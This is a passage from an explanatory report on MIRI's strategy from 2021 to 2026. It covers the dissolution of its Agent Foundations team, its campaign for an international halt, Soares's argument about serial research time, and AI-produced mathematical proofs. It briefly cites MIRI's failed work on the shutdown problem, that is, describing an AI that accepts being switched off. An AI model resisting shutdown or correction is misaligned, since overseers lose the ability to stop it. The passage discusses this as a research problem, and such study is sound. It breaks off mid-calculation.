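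These problems made each other worse. In 2017 MIRI had already said that developers could not align most kinds of AGI after the fact without "long, multi-year delays". Once the leading systems were opaque, even the two-year lead that Yudkowsky had called adequate looked too short by MIRI's own estimate. But MIRI published no calculation of how long the alignment work would take. Someone who thinks that developers could align an opaque network within a year, or that the leading companies would agree to wait for each other, can accept nearly all of MIRI's argument and still be hopeful. Prompted by Critch, Yudkowsky added a preface to the discussion warning that gloom about coordination could be self-fulfilling. He thought some people at the top of DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

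### What replaced it

At first MIRI had no new plan. In 2022 Bensinger wrote that he wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches to alignment, including ones that would probably fail but would help a lot if they worked. The field could then concentrate on whichever did best. *Have We Already Lost* (2026) judged that ambitious safety research had largely not paid off, while AI was progressing so fast that it might take over nearly all coding by 2028.

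MIRI meanwhile turned to campaigning for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. It still wanted a stable period in which people could think, but now wanted governments to provide one without using AGI. In 2021 Yudkowsky had been skeptical of a similar idea, using public fear to slow AI research. He thought it might gain a few months or perhaps two years, and asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?"

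His later answer was that people could use a long delay to make themselves more intelligent. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* dismisses this as waiting indefinitely for unrelated breakthroughs, but treats it as the only reason anyone has given to think that going slower would lead to better decisions. In the discussion of Dai's essay, a commenter pointed out that most of today's geniuses don't work on AI safety, and that creating more of them might speed up dangerous research just as much. That is a serious problem for a plan to enhance intelligence without halting AI development. If a halt held, the new geniuses could not legally build the dangerous machines, but governments would have to enforce it for the decades these people would take to grow up.

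## The end of the Agent Foundations team

After its 2017 programme failed and before it began campaigning for a halt, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 searching for more promising plans, writing up its views and discussing them with other researchers, according to its January 2024 strategy update. It also published chat logs of arguments between Yudkowsky and people such as Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, listed in its *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021). It gave "smaller-scale support" to Agent Foundations and to what was left of the 2017 programme. MIRI did not try to expand the Agent Foundations team, which stayed the same size.

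### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, MIRI (2021) offered $1.2 million in prizes and budgets for a dataset that might make language models easier to understand. It wanted to train a model to run text adventures, in which a player types an action and the model describes what happens next. Before each description, the model would also write notes on its thinking. In MIRI's example, the player is a student at a magical academy who hears a shout. The notes record that a fire mage called Morven has found a zombie, and that the player's roommate recognizes Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The player sees only the roommate's remark that it sounded like Morven. People reading such notes might be able to predict where the story was going, or change a note and check that the story changed too.

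Soares had little hope for alignment plans that relied on readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether modern AI could work that way. The project was less ambitious than Chris Olah's attempts to look inside neural networks. The notes would come from the same opaque network as the story, and MIRI didn't try to control how the network produced them.

MIRI wanted about a hundred adventures of 1,000 steps, each of which would be about 300,000 words long and take a skilled author about two months. It had tried to do the work privately in mid-2021, because the method might also make models more capable, but progress had been too slow. It hoped the prize would also attract somebody who could run projects without constant help from Yudkowsky and Soares, who thought a shortage of such people was the main limit on what MIRI could do.

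MIRI closed the project in May 2024. "Neither hope played out," it wrote in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), and the field had moved on. A dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might not be useful more than two years later. Evidently, MIRI's experiments on the kind of AI that companies were building could come too late, just as its theory could.

### A research group under Soares

From September 2022, Soares mentored a separate group of young researchers. Thomas Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett were the first members, and three others joined in 2023. The group began by studying the "sharp left turn", Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. They ended up studying idealized forms of goal-directed thinking.

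Several members looked back on the year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by what they had produced. They usually worked on a problem for a few days or months, found it intractable or beside the point, and dropped it. Soares talked with them about four hours a day, one week in six. He withheld most of his detailed ideas because he thought they might help people build more powerful AI. The group avoided sharing its work with outsiders. When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa wished he had heard them earlier and left sooner.

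Jeremy Gillen had a much better experience and thought the secrecy was basically reasonable. He still called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Barnett also thought it seemed to have failed, although it taught him a lot about why Soares expected other people's proposals to fail.

In one of Gillen's examples, he wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. He started with an agent that represented the world as a network of variables linked by probabilities. It could replace one part of the network with a more detailed version while its goal stayed attached to the rest. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence, because it would have to predict how it would plan later, when it knew more. This led the group back to MIRI's older work on Vingean reflection and logical induction,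 which Gillen came to respect more because he had run into the need for it without meaning to. This is only modest evidence that Agent Foundations had found real problems, because these researchers had been learning from Soares and might have been inclined to see things as MIRI did.

### Bensinger's account of the leaders' view

By 2022, Soares and Yudkowsky had stopped concentrating on their own alignment research. Rob Bensinger explained to Mitchell Porter that the research was producing results, but "too slowly" for them to think that humanity's survival was likely to depend on it. They didn't know what research would meet that standard, and preferred to compare their views with other people's and watch for better ideas.

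Bensinger also gave a broader version, in which a critical mass of MIRI's research leaders held this view and gave a lot of weight to what Soares and Yudkowsky thought. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had reviewed his comment, but MIRI gave almost the same reason when it parted with the team two years later, which supports his account.

In 2022 this view didn't yet lead MIRI to close any of its research. A MIRI staff member said the organization had two standards for research. If an idea had even "a tiny scrap of hope", MIRI would make sure somebody funded it, at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea had a significant amount of hope, MIRI would commit everything it had. Several lines of research met the lower standard, but none met the higher one. Researchers at MIRI could therefore continue as they saw fit, and the staff member called MIRI "as good a place as any" for such work.

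### Policy and communications first

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed MIRI's estimate of what it could achieve by talking to the public. In early 2023 Yudkowsky gave a long interview to the podcast *Bankless* and wrote an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The response surprised MIRI, which was used to people in the technology industry dismissing its arguments.

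MIRI also changed its leadership that year. Malo Bourgon, its longest-serving staff member after Yudkowsky, became chief executive, while Soares became president and Yudkowsky chaired the board. Soares wrote in MIRI's announcement that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen "many hopeful paths before us". He, Yudkowsky and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund his own choices, and MIRI as a whole funded further research.

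Bourgon set out the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would try to secure an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and would explain the danger to a wide audience. It would still do several kinds of research, including on alignment, but policy and communications would probably take priority. Bourgon thought the policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of MIRI's staff expected, and most of its researchers now thought AGI would arrive in under ten years.

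A note to the update gave another reason to do less alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not try to solve alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. Even with plenty of time, they would not have wanted people as they are now to rely on solving the problem.

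Another note recorded a dissent under the heading "Lisa comments". Lisa was almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, whom Bourgon thanked for her thoughts on the post. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought that in the medium to long term it had more of an advantage over others in research. She wanted more experimental staff and more technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by persuading decision makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

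In her dissent, Thiergart suggested using the Agent Foundations team's experience to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators, rather than continuing its work unchanged. In the spring MIRI gave her much of what she had asked for by creating a Technical Governance Team under her management. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, reported that the new team consisted of Thiergart and Barnett and would grow to five to eight people by the end of the year. It would study the weaknesses of AI companies' safety policies and advise governments. Barnett had wondered the previous September whether alignment was too hard and people who shared MIRI's views should "just do communications and politics instead". Stewart also wrote that MIRI was continuing to support various technical research programmes, but two months later it announced the end of one of them, Agent Foundations.

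### The parting in June 2024

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes" and turned to other priorities. The word "sponsored" suggests that the team depended on the two men for support inside MIRI. If so, it had nobody of equal influence to argue for keeping it.

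MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In such an arrangement, an established charity handles the money and legal paperwork of a group that raises its own funds. MIRI already sponsored the research group AI Impacts this way. In the newsletter, MIRI didn't explain why its leaders had rejected either option. It praised the team's "stellar work" and called it a true attempt at one of humanity's most important challenges.

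That August, Abram Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. Taking part in the decision, and then applying for grants and jobs, had used up much of his research time that year. He had no funding yet and invited readers to support him through small regular payments. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing.

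Demski also disagreed with some of his former colleagues about secrecy. He thought some research should stay secret, but doing secret research at MIRI had left him feeling burned out. Something was always supposed to happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he had never known what. He thought secrecy slowed research significantly because it cut researchers off from feedback. In 2018, Soares had expected nondisclosure to speed MIRI up. Demski's testimony, after years of working under the policy, counts against that prediction, although the policy may have suited other researchers.

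### Why not fund the research that a halt is for?

A reader of the newsletter on LessWrong thought the decision didn't fit MIRI's own plan, because the benefit of a pause is that people can use the extra time. The reader asked why MIRI, if it believed that certain problems had to be solved for the future to go well, wouldn't at least act as fiscal sponsor for the people working on them. Even if MIRI hoped to leave the problems to a more intelligent generation, the reader added, it would presumably want to hand that generation as much earlier work as possible. Another reader argued that delaying AGI by a year achieves little if nobody does useful alignment research in that year.

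Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders collectively had too little hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He thought it was good on balance that the research existed. He said MIRI remained open to promising projects that suited it, whether or not they would need a pause to be useful.

This reasonably explains why MIRI stopped spending its own money and attention on the team. It explains the decision about fiscal sponsorship less well, since donors who believed in the research would have paid for it. MIRI would still have had to manage the arrangement, and it might not have wanted its name on research its leaders had lost hope in, but it gave neither reason.

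The official reason also depends on how long the "relevant timeframes" are. In January MIRI had said it was pessimistic that technical research would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time. If its campaign succeeded, they would have that time, and slow theoretical work would look much more promising. MIRI thought success very unlikely, which makes its lack of interest in slow research easier to understand. But it had still chosen to focus on the campaign, and Agent Foundations would be most useful if the campaign succeeded.

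Some supporters of the team came to think it would be better off leaving MIRI. One had written an open letter urging MIRI not to drop the team, but didn't publish it. After talking with the researchers, this supporter concluded that they would be healthier in their own institution, where they could set their own agenda and raise their own money, than in one that had no hope in their work. Someone else thought the split would free MIRI to be more controversial and make it easier for the researchers to get money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

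### Agent foundations outside MIRI

The new institution was slow to appear. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but received relatively little money. For a time it seemed the researchers would have to apply for grants individually.

The work continued anyway. Demski and his co-authors published their theorems on trust in 2025, and Sam Eisenstat developed condensation, his theory of concepts. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says the tradition he wants to build on also includes Factored Space Models, a theory of cause and effect that grew out of Garrabrant's finite factored sets.

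In 2026, Gillen announced a team that would reunite many of these people. He, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni were forming it at a new nonprofit called Resolution, to continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". They were working on concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. They planned to recruit experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

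Researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, founded Resolution, which was originally called Sequent. Resolution argued in its launch announcement that AI companies' experiments were unlikely to give anyone good reason, before training a superintelligent system, to be confident that it would be safe. Resolution therefore combines theory with experiments, and hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By the end of June, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had explained its portfolio of neglected research in an interview with Reed (2026).

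The money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is Resolution's only funder at first. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing power Resolution needs. Agent foundations is just one of Resolution's areas, so only part of the money will go to Gillen's team. Still, research for which people had been seeking small grants now has a place at an organization with a larger budget than MIRI ever gave it.

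Resolution expects that some deep ideas from agent foundations could be applied to existing language models, though researchers developed them for more distant goals. It also wants to use AI to speed up the theoretical work. Gillen was unsure how much this would help his team, and had worried that automating research might make AI more capable and leave less time for alignment. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid that kind of work.

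The new team sees its prospects much as MIRI's leaders do. Gillen wrote that agent foundations, like most AI safety work in his opinion, was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon. He considered efforts to delay or stop the race generally more important than technical research, but still saw value in gradually working out what people would eventually need to know. He and MIRI largely agreed that such research would probably come too late, and disagreed mainly about whether it was still worth continuing.

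MIRI kept doing some alignment research after the team left, "though much less than before", a member of its communications team told Roko, a forum user, later in 2024. By December 2025, *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* mentioned only a communications team and a governance team working towards an international halt. The fundraiser missed its $6 million target, but MIRI soon received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

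In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked which of MIRI's past projects were its greatest successes. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, named the Agent Foundations team first, calling it "a slam dunk at the time". Sabien thought the team had produced a lot of good research, and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. Sabien said this opinion did not represent Yudkowsky, Soares or Bourgon, but it is compatible with their decision, which depended on whether the work would be finished in time.

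## Can foundational theory arrive in time?

MIRI gave its reason for parting with the Agent Foundations team briefly, but a longer argument lies behind it. In MIRI's 2018 update, Nate Soares wrote that naming the alignment problem precisely was likely to be "a serial challenge", because people can't resolve some confusions until they have resolved others. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he explained why this matters if AGI is near. Put together, the argument has five premises:

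1. Some of the insights that alignment needs must wait for earlier ones.
2. The chain of insights still to come is long.
3. AGI will arrive before anyone reaches the end of the chain.
4. Adding researchers can't shorten the chain much.
5. Nothing else will provide the missing time.

Soares uses "serial time" to mean the calendar time that research needs because each step depends on the one before, however many people work on it. He thought a theory of minds would need the kind of work Einstein did on general relativity, where one person spends years rebuilding the basic concepts. Studying an existing AI's behavior is different because many people can make observations at once.

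### The arithmetic

Soares imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, and adding people doesn't make them any faster. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anyone who then brings AGI two years closer makes success impossible, even if they complete all 900 years of divisible work along the way.

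If the divisible work can't start until the theory is ready, the total time is

*T* = *S* + *P*/*N*,

where *S* is the length of the chain in years, *P* is the divisible work in person-years and *N* is the number of researchers. With Soares's 900 person-years of divisible work, this gives:

| Length of the chain | Total with 90 researchers | Total with 180 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 10 years | 5 years |
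| 3 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| 10 years | 20 years | 15 years |
| 25 years | 35 years | 30 years |

Doubling the number of researchers always saves five years, which is half the total if there is no chain but only a seventh if the chain takes 25 years.

In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52 years. Only the shortest of the three chains in the table would end within nine years, and only with 180 researchers. The ten-year chain would end about five months after even the mean. If people could do the divisible work before the theory was finished, it would end before the mean but still after the median. The 25-year chain would be far too late even then.

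By late 2026 some forecasts were much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. MIRI's poll defined AGI differently, but this forecast would leave people about a year before machines can take over the research.

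Every row in the table takes more than a year, even the one with no chain, so on this forecast it hardly matters whether theory is serial. The argument counts against theory in particular only if the deadline leaves enough time for the divisible work but not for the chain. With a deadline of a year or two, it counts equally against any other alignment research that needs years of human work.

### How long is the chain?

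Nobody has measured how long foundational alignment theory would take to develop. Soares chose 25 years as an illustration, and he thought that figure was optimistic. In his reading of history, a field often develops around slightly wrong concepts until a generation trained in them understands the subject well enough to replace them. If alignment needed three such rounds, he doubted that any number of people could complete them in five years.

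MIRI's own results took very different amounts of time. Logical induction came two years after the 2014 agenda, while the tiling problem from 2013 still had only partial answers in 2025. Some projects depended on earlier work. For example, a weakness of logical induction became an obstacle to Demski's work on tiling. Others, such as infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames, ran in parallel. The record therefore supports the first premise better than the second.

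Mathematics offers a rough comparison. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looked at conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated that half remain open after about 100 years. At that rate, a conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in any given nine years. If alignment depended on even one problem like this, nine years would probably not be enough. But people remember a conjecture partly because it stayed open for a long time, so the sample makes open problems look harder than they usually are. Also, far fewer people had worked on MIRI's problems.

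A reader of Soares's note questioned whether alignment needs a complete theory. Developers might learn practical methods that work for AIs of about human level, then use those AIs to improve the methods before building anything more capable. The reader called this "alignment escape velocity". It would work only if the methods stayed ahead of AI capabilities, which the reader thought would probably require an agreement not to build AI that nobody yet knew how to align.

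Another reader pointed out that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theoretical science. Engineers can divide their work more easily, as they showed by developing technology faster during wars. The reply was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to do it even in principle. Once somebody did, many engineers could help.

### Would more researchers help?

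Soares also doubted that alignment researchers "stack", meaning that four times as many would finish in about a quarter of the time. He found that whenever someone arrived with the vision to lead research, they set off in a new direction. Yudkowsky's work didn't speed up Paul Christiano's, and neither man's sped up Vanessa Kosoy's. He thought a good partner might double a leader's pace, as Alex Appel perhaps had for Kosoy. Soares had tried several ways to get research leaders to pursue the same direction, and all had failed.

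Starting more research directions saves time because some will succeed sooner than others. Suppose each succeeds after between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One direction then takes 30 years on average, the first of four to succeed takes 18, and the first of nine takes 14. Adding directions can't reduce the wait below 10 years, but the first few additions save a lot of time. Soares accepted that new people would help a little in this way. How much they would help depends on how widely the lengths vary, which nobody knows.

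The calculation also assumes that new researchers choose directions that could work. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the field rewards people for working on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. If so, most newcomers would add to the work that can be divided among many people, without shortening the chain of steps that must be done in order.

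Soares still called agent foundations a neglected area that "deserves far more effort" in his 2022 note, although he guessed it wouldn't work and didn't want everyone to do it. He reasoned soundly that if one part of a project takes the longest and nobody can speed it up, people should start on it first. The serial nature of theory is a reason to give it up only for someone who thinks it is already too late to finish.

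### How sure can anyone be about the deadline?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Demski debated this with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the logical induction paper. Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to think there was about a 50% chance that, by 2029, AI would be rapidly improving itself without limit. Demski admitted that his view depended on whom he had talked to last. After talking with Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, he expected superintelligence to take decades, and after talking with forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo, he expected it within ten years.

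Benson-Tilsen's main objection was that a strong mind needs many ideas about how to think, which evolution found through an enormous search. People have found few of them, and AI's success on familiar tasks is weak evidence that engineers have found the rest. In Benson-Tilsen's view, language models get their ideas by copying, whereas children work out what a chair is before they learn the word. Forecasters who see models master one task after another assume, without explaining why, that truly new ideas will come next.

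Demski agreed that models did badly on new ideas. He could learn category theory from a model as if from a textbook, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a new way. When he asked it to prove a new theorem, it often assumed what it was supposed to prove. But he had seen developers remove earlier limits. A model trained only to imitate human writing can't do much better than the writers. Developers then began rewarding answers that people preferred, and later answers that a computer could check, which let models learn from their own successful reasoning.

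He also thought developers didn't have to find every missing idea themselves, because they only had to make AI good enough at AI research to take over the search. They could also recover from mistakes along the way. If an attempt to make AI more capable fails, they can try again, but there may be no second chance after a failure to control a superintelligence.

Demski proved right about part of this dispute in 2026, when AI models proved theorems that no one had been able to prove. These proofs also gave forecasters reason to be less confident. A week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, a forecasting site still expected one around 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In July, the site had expected one in the 2040s.

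### Work that helps only if AGI is late

A research programme that needs 15 years is useless if AGI comes in five. But someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will take longer than 15 years still has a reason to start, because the programme's expected value is a fifth of what it would be if they were sure of having enough time. If that chance falls to 2%, the expected value falls by nine tenths.

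Benson-Tilsen thought people trying to reduce the danger from AI put too much effort into plans for the next ten years. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* proposes that some people should work on things that would save humanity if AGI came in 20 or 50 years. A reader of *Broad timelines* replied that most people should still plan for an early arrival, because fewer people are ready for it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less.

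This reply is a good reason for most researchers to work on short-term plans, but some could still work on longer-term theory. Few people worked on agent foundations, and continuing their work would have taken only a small share of the field's effort. The case for continuing it weakens as the forecast time left gets shorter, unless the theory can be developed faster too.

### AI starts proving theorems

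On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI model's solutions to 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that the model had fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they estimated very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on about one in eleven. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception. OpenAI soon had to withdraw three of the proofs.

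Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, about how sharply waves can focus. They also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, describes how closely the number of primes below a given size follows a known formula.

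*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved within six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. At the historical rate AI Impacts found, about one conjecture on a list of 100 would be solved every year and a half. The two lists differ, but 32 in six months is roughly ninety times as fast.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, on mostly software tasks. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

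*Thomas Kwa's Shortform* explains that a time horizon measures how much serial human labor a model can replace, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much sooner than a person would. This matters for Soares's argument because faster thinkers could shorten his chain of steps, even though extra people would do little to shorten it. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast as a person could finish a 25-year chain in two and a half years, as long as no step had to wait for something slower.

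If METR's trend continued, time horizons would reach the length of the whole chain early in 2030. Twenty-five years of full-time work is about 50,000 hours, which is eleven doublings from 27 hours, and at 3.6 months each those doublings take a little over three years. The calculation mainly shows how quickly exponential growth could extend time horizons to cover a long chain. It is a poor forecast for alignment theory, because nobody has measured a time horizon for this kind of theory, and Kwa warns that horizons differ between subjects by orders of magnitude.

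### From conjectures to concepts

All these proofs answered questions that people had already stated, but much of MIRI's research was meant to find the right question. One problem was how to determine what would follow if an agent's decision function had a different output. Nobody knows what a correct answer would look like, so nobody can yet write down a conjecture whose proof would provide one. A system that proves theorems can't start on that problem until somebody makes it more precise.

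METR's results suggest that AI was still weaker at this kind of work. In one test, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new ways to evaluate AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of proofs because a computer can check which ones are correct. It is harder to train a model to choose research directions, because success may take years to recognize.

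Proving theorems and finding concepts overlap, however. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof includes something close to a conceptual discovery. A Soviet mathematician, Sergei Stepanov, had used multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, in an argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches from a toy problem and found a promising setting to try this in. Claude then proposed using a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which would partly fill the role of multiplicity. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, the chain would have √*X* links. Alpöge thought this line alone would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

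Roman Sauer reported a different kind of creativity in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favorite trick of his is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used this trick to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Both examples go well beyond routine calculation, but in both, a proof could show whether the idea had worked.

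Parts of agent foundations offer similar tests. Garrabrant and his colleagues could check their criterion for logical induction against a list of desired properties. An AI could search for definitions by trying to prove that each candidate has the properties on such a list. The five conditions for corrigibility could serve as one list, and an AI could also try to weaken specific assumptions in Demski's theorems on trust. Results like these might come quickly, but people would still have to decide whether the list captured what they cared about, and nobody has a good list for MIRI's hardest problems.

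The most convincing sign that Resolution's plan to use AI for theory works would be a new definition that experienced researchers find clearer than their own, rather than another proof about an old definition.

### Proof without understanding

Even a correct theorem might not achieve deconfusion, because that depends on people understanding it. Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis, but Torres (2026) notes in *No. 035* that their checks don't explain the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

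A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long to read would still show that the hypothesis is true. But MIRI wanted theory so that developers could understand what they were building and explain why it was safe. A proof too long to read could guarantee that a system has some formal property, but not that the property is the one people need.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expected mathematicians to find many new uses for the ideas in OpenAI's October papers once they understood them. He later guessed that it would take years to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof. If people have to do this for alignment theory, it will add a delay that AI can't shorten just by proving theorems faster. Alpöge, however, expected others to simplify his proof very soon. AI can also help with explanations, but readers would need a way to tell whether an explanation was honest or merely persuasive.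 Lean removes the need to trust whoever wrote a proof, but it can't check an argument about whether a definition is the right one.

### A faster theorist and a nearer deadline

AI also speeds up the work that brings AGI closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these figures.

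Suppose that without any help from AI, the theory would take 25 years and AGI would take 9. If AI speeds up both by the same factor, AGI still comes first. For the theory to come first, AI has to speed up work on it by about 2.8 times as much as work on AGI (25 divided by 9).

Theory has one advantage here because a proof needs no large experiment, while AI research must often wait for a model to finish training. But AI research has clear measures of success, and a developer who gets something wrong can try again. Yudkowsky said the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Alignment theory would benefit less wherever its hard part is finding concepts. So by late 2026, AI had made the second premise much less certain but had probably strengthened the third.

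### If governments bought the time

A long halt would change the comparison because developers would stop getting closer to AGI while theorists kept working. In Soares's model, 180 people could finish even the 25-year chain and everything after it during a 30-year halt. One reader of his note thought that people could also raise a generation of much more intelligent adults in about 30 years, though this also takes serial time, which adding more people can't shorten.

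AI could make the necessary halt much shorter. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed stopping new large training runs, which would leave existing models available. Mathematicians could keep using them to test definitions and prove theorems, and would have time to understand the results. If this made theory five times as fast, the 25-year chain would take five years. A halt that also banned today's strongest models would remove that help. If the halt might collapse at any moment, researchers would be pushed back towards whatever they could finish soonest.

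## Does one small team's failure show that alignment is hard?

Even if governments halted AI development for decades, somebody would still have to solve alignment, and MIRI's record might seem to show how hard that will be. People could draw several conclusions from it:

- Alignment was too hard for MIRI's staff in the years they worked on it.
- Alignment is hard by the routes MIRI took, which were a mathematical theory of agents and a replacement for gradient descent.
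- Alignment is hard by any route.

Saying that MIRI's staff found alignment too hard adds little to saying that they failed. Someone choosing between funding other alignment research and campaigning for a halt needs to know whether alignment is hard whatever approach researchers take.

### What MIRI's leaders concluded

When Soares announced in December 2020 that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", he named "the inherent difficulty of the domain" as one possible cause, alongside MIRI's own mistakes and a flawed theory. He didn't conclude from the failure that alignment is hard. He separately gave the difficulty of alignment as a reason for stopping, writing that MIRI was moving too slowly given how far off AGI might be and "our sense of the difficulty of the alignment problem". He and Yudkowsky already believed that alignment was hard, and this belief helped them decide that the project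 had failed, so using their decision as evidence for the belief would be circular.

MIRI was also pessimistic before its research failed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy described MIRI as pessimistic about how difficult it would be to make AI safe by robust and general methods. In 2020 MIRI wrote that losing faith in its own project "hasn't reduced our pessimism about the field of alternatives".

In the September 2021 discussion that MIRI later published, a participant asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook was mainly due to technical or social reasons. He answered, "Technical difficulties." He defended this mostly with arguments about how a very capable AI would think, which he could have made even if MIRI had never done any research. He came closer to arguing from his own experience when someone asked what other people should work on. He wondered what they were supposed to do about alignment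 "when I'm not sure what to try there myself".

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky openly used MIRI's failure as evidence about what anybody could do. To support his claim that corrigibility runs against the way capable planners think, he pointed out that MIRI had worked on the shutdown problem without finding any consistent mathematical description of an AI that accepts being switched off.

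The essay also sets a low standard for success: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." Yudkowsky thought nearly all the difficulty lay in making an AGI that was less than certain to kill everyone, and that cutting the risk from there to under 5% would take only slightly more work. MIRI's researchers had aimed much higher, at understanding how an AI reasons and why it is safe. Their failure to reach that understanding doesn't show that the lower standard requires it.

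### How much one failure can change an estimate

Bayes' theorem shows how far a failure should change someone's mind. Suppose alignment is either very hard or moderately hard. Then

P(very hard | failure) / P(moderate | failure) = P(very hard) / P(moderate) × P(failure | very hard) / P(failure | moderate).

The last fraction compares how likely the team was to fail on a very hard problem with how likely it was to fail on a moderately hard one. If the two probabilities are almost equal, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

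Take somebody who starts out thinking that both are equally likely, and who expects any team to fail 99% of the time if alignment is very hard. The numbers below are invented to show how much depends on the team:

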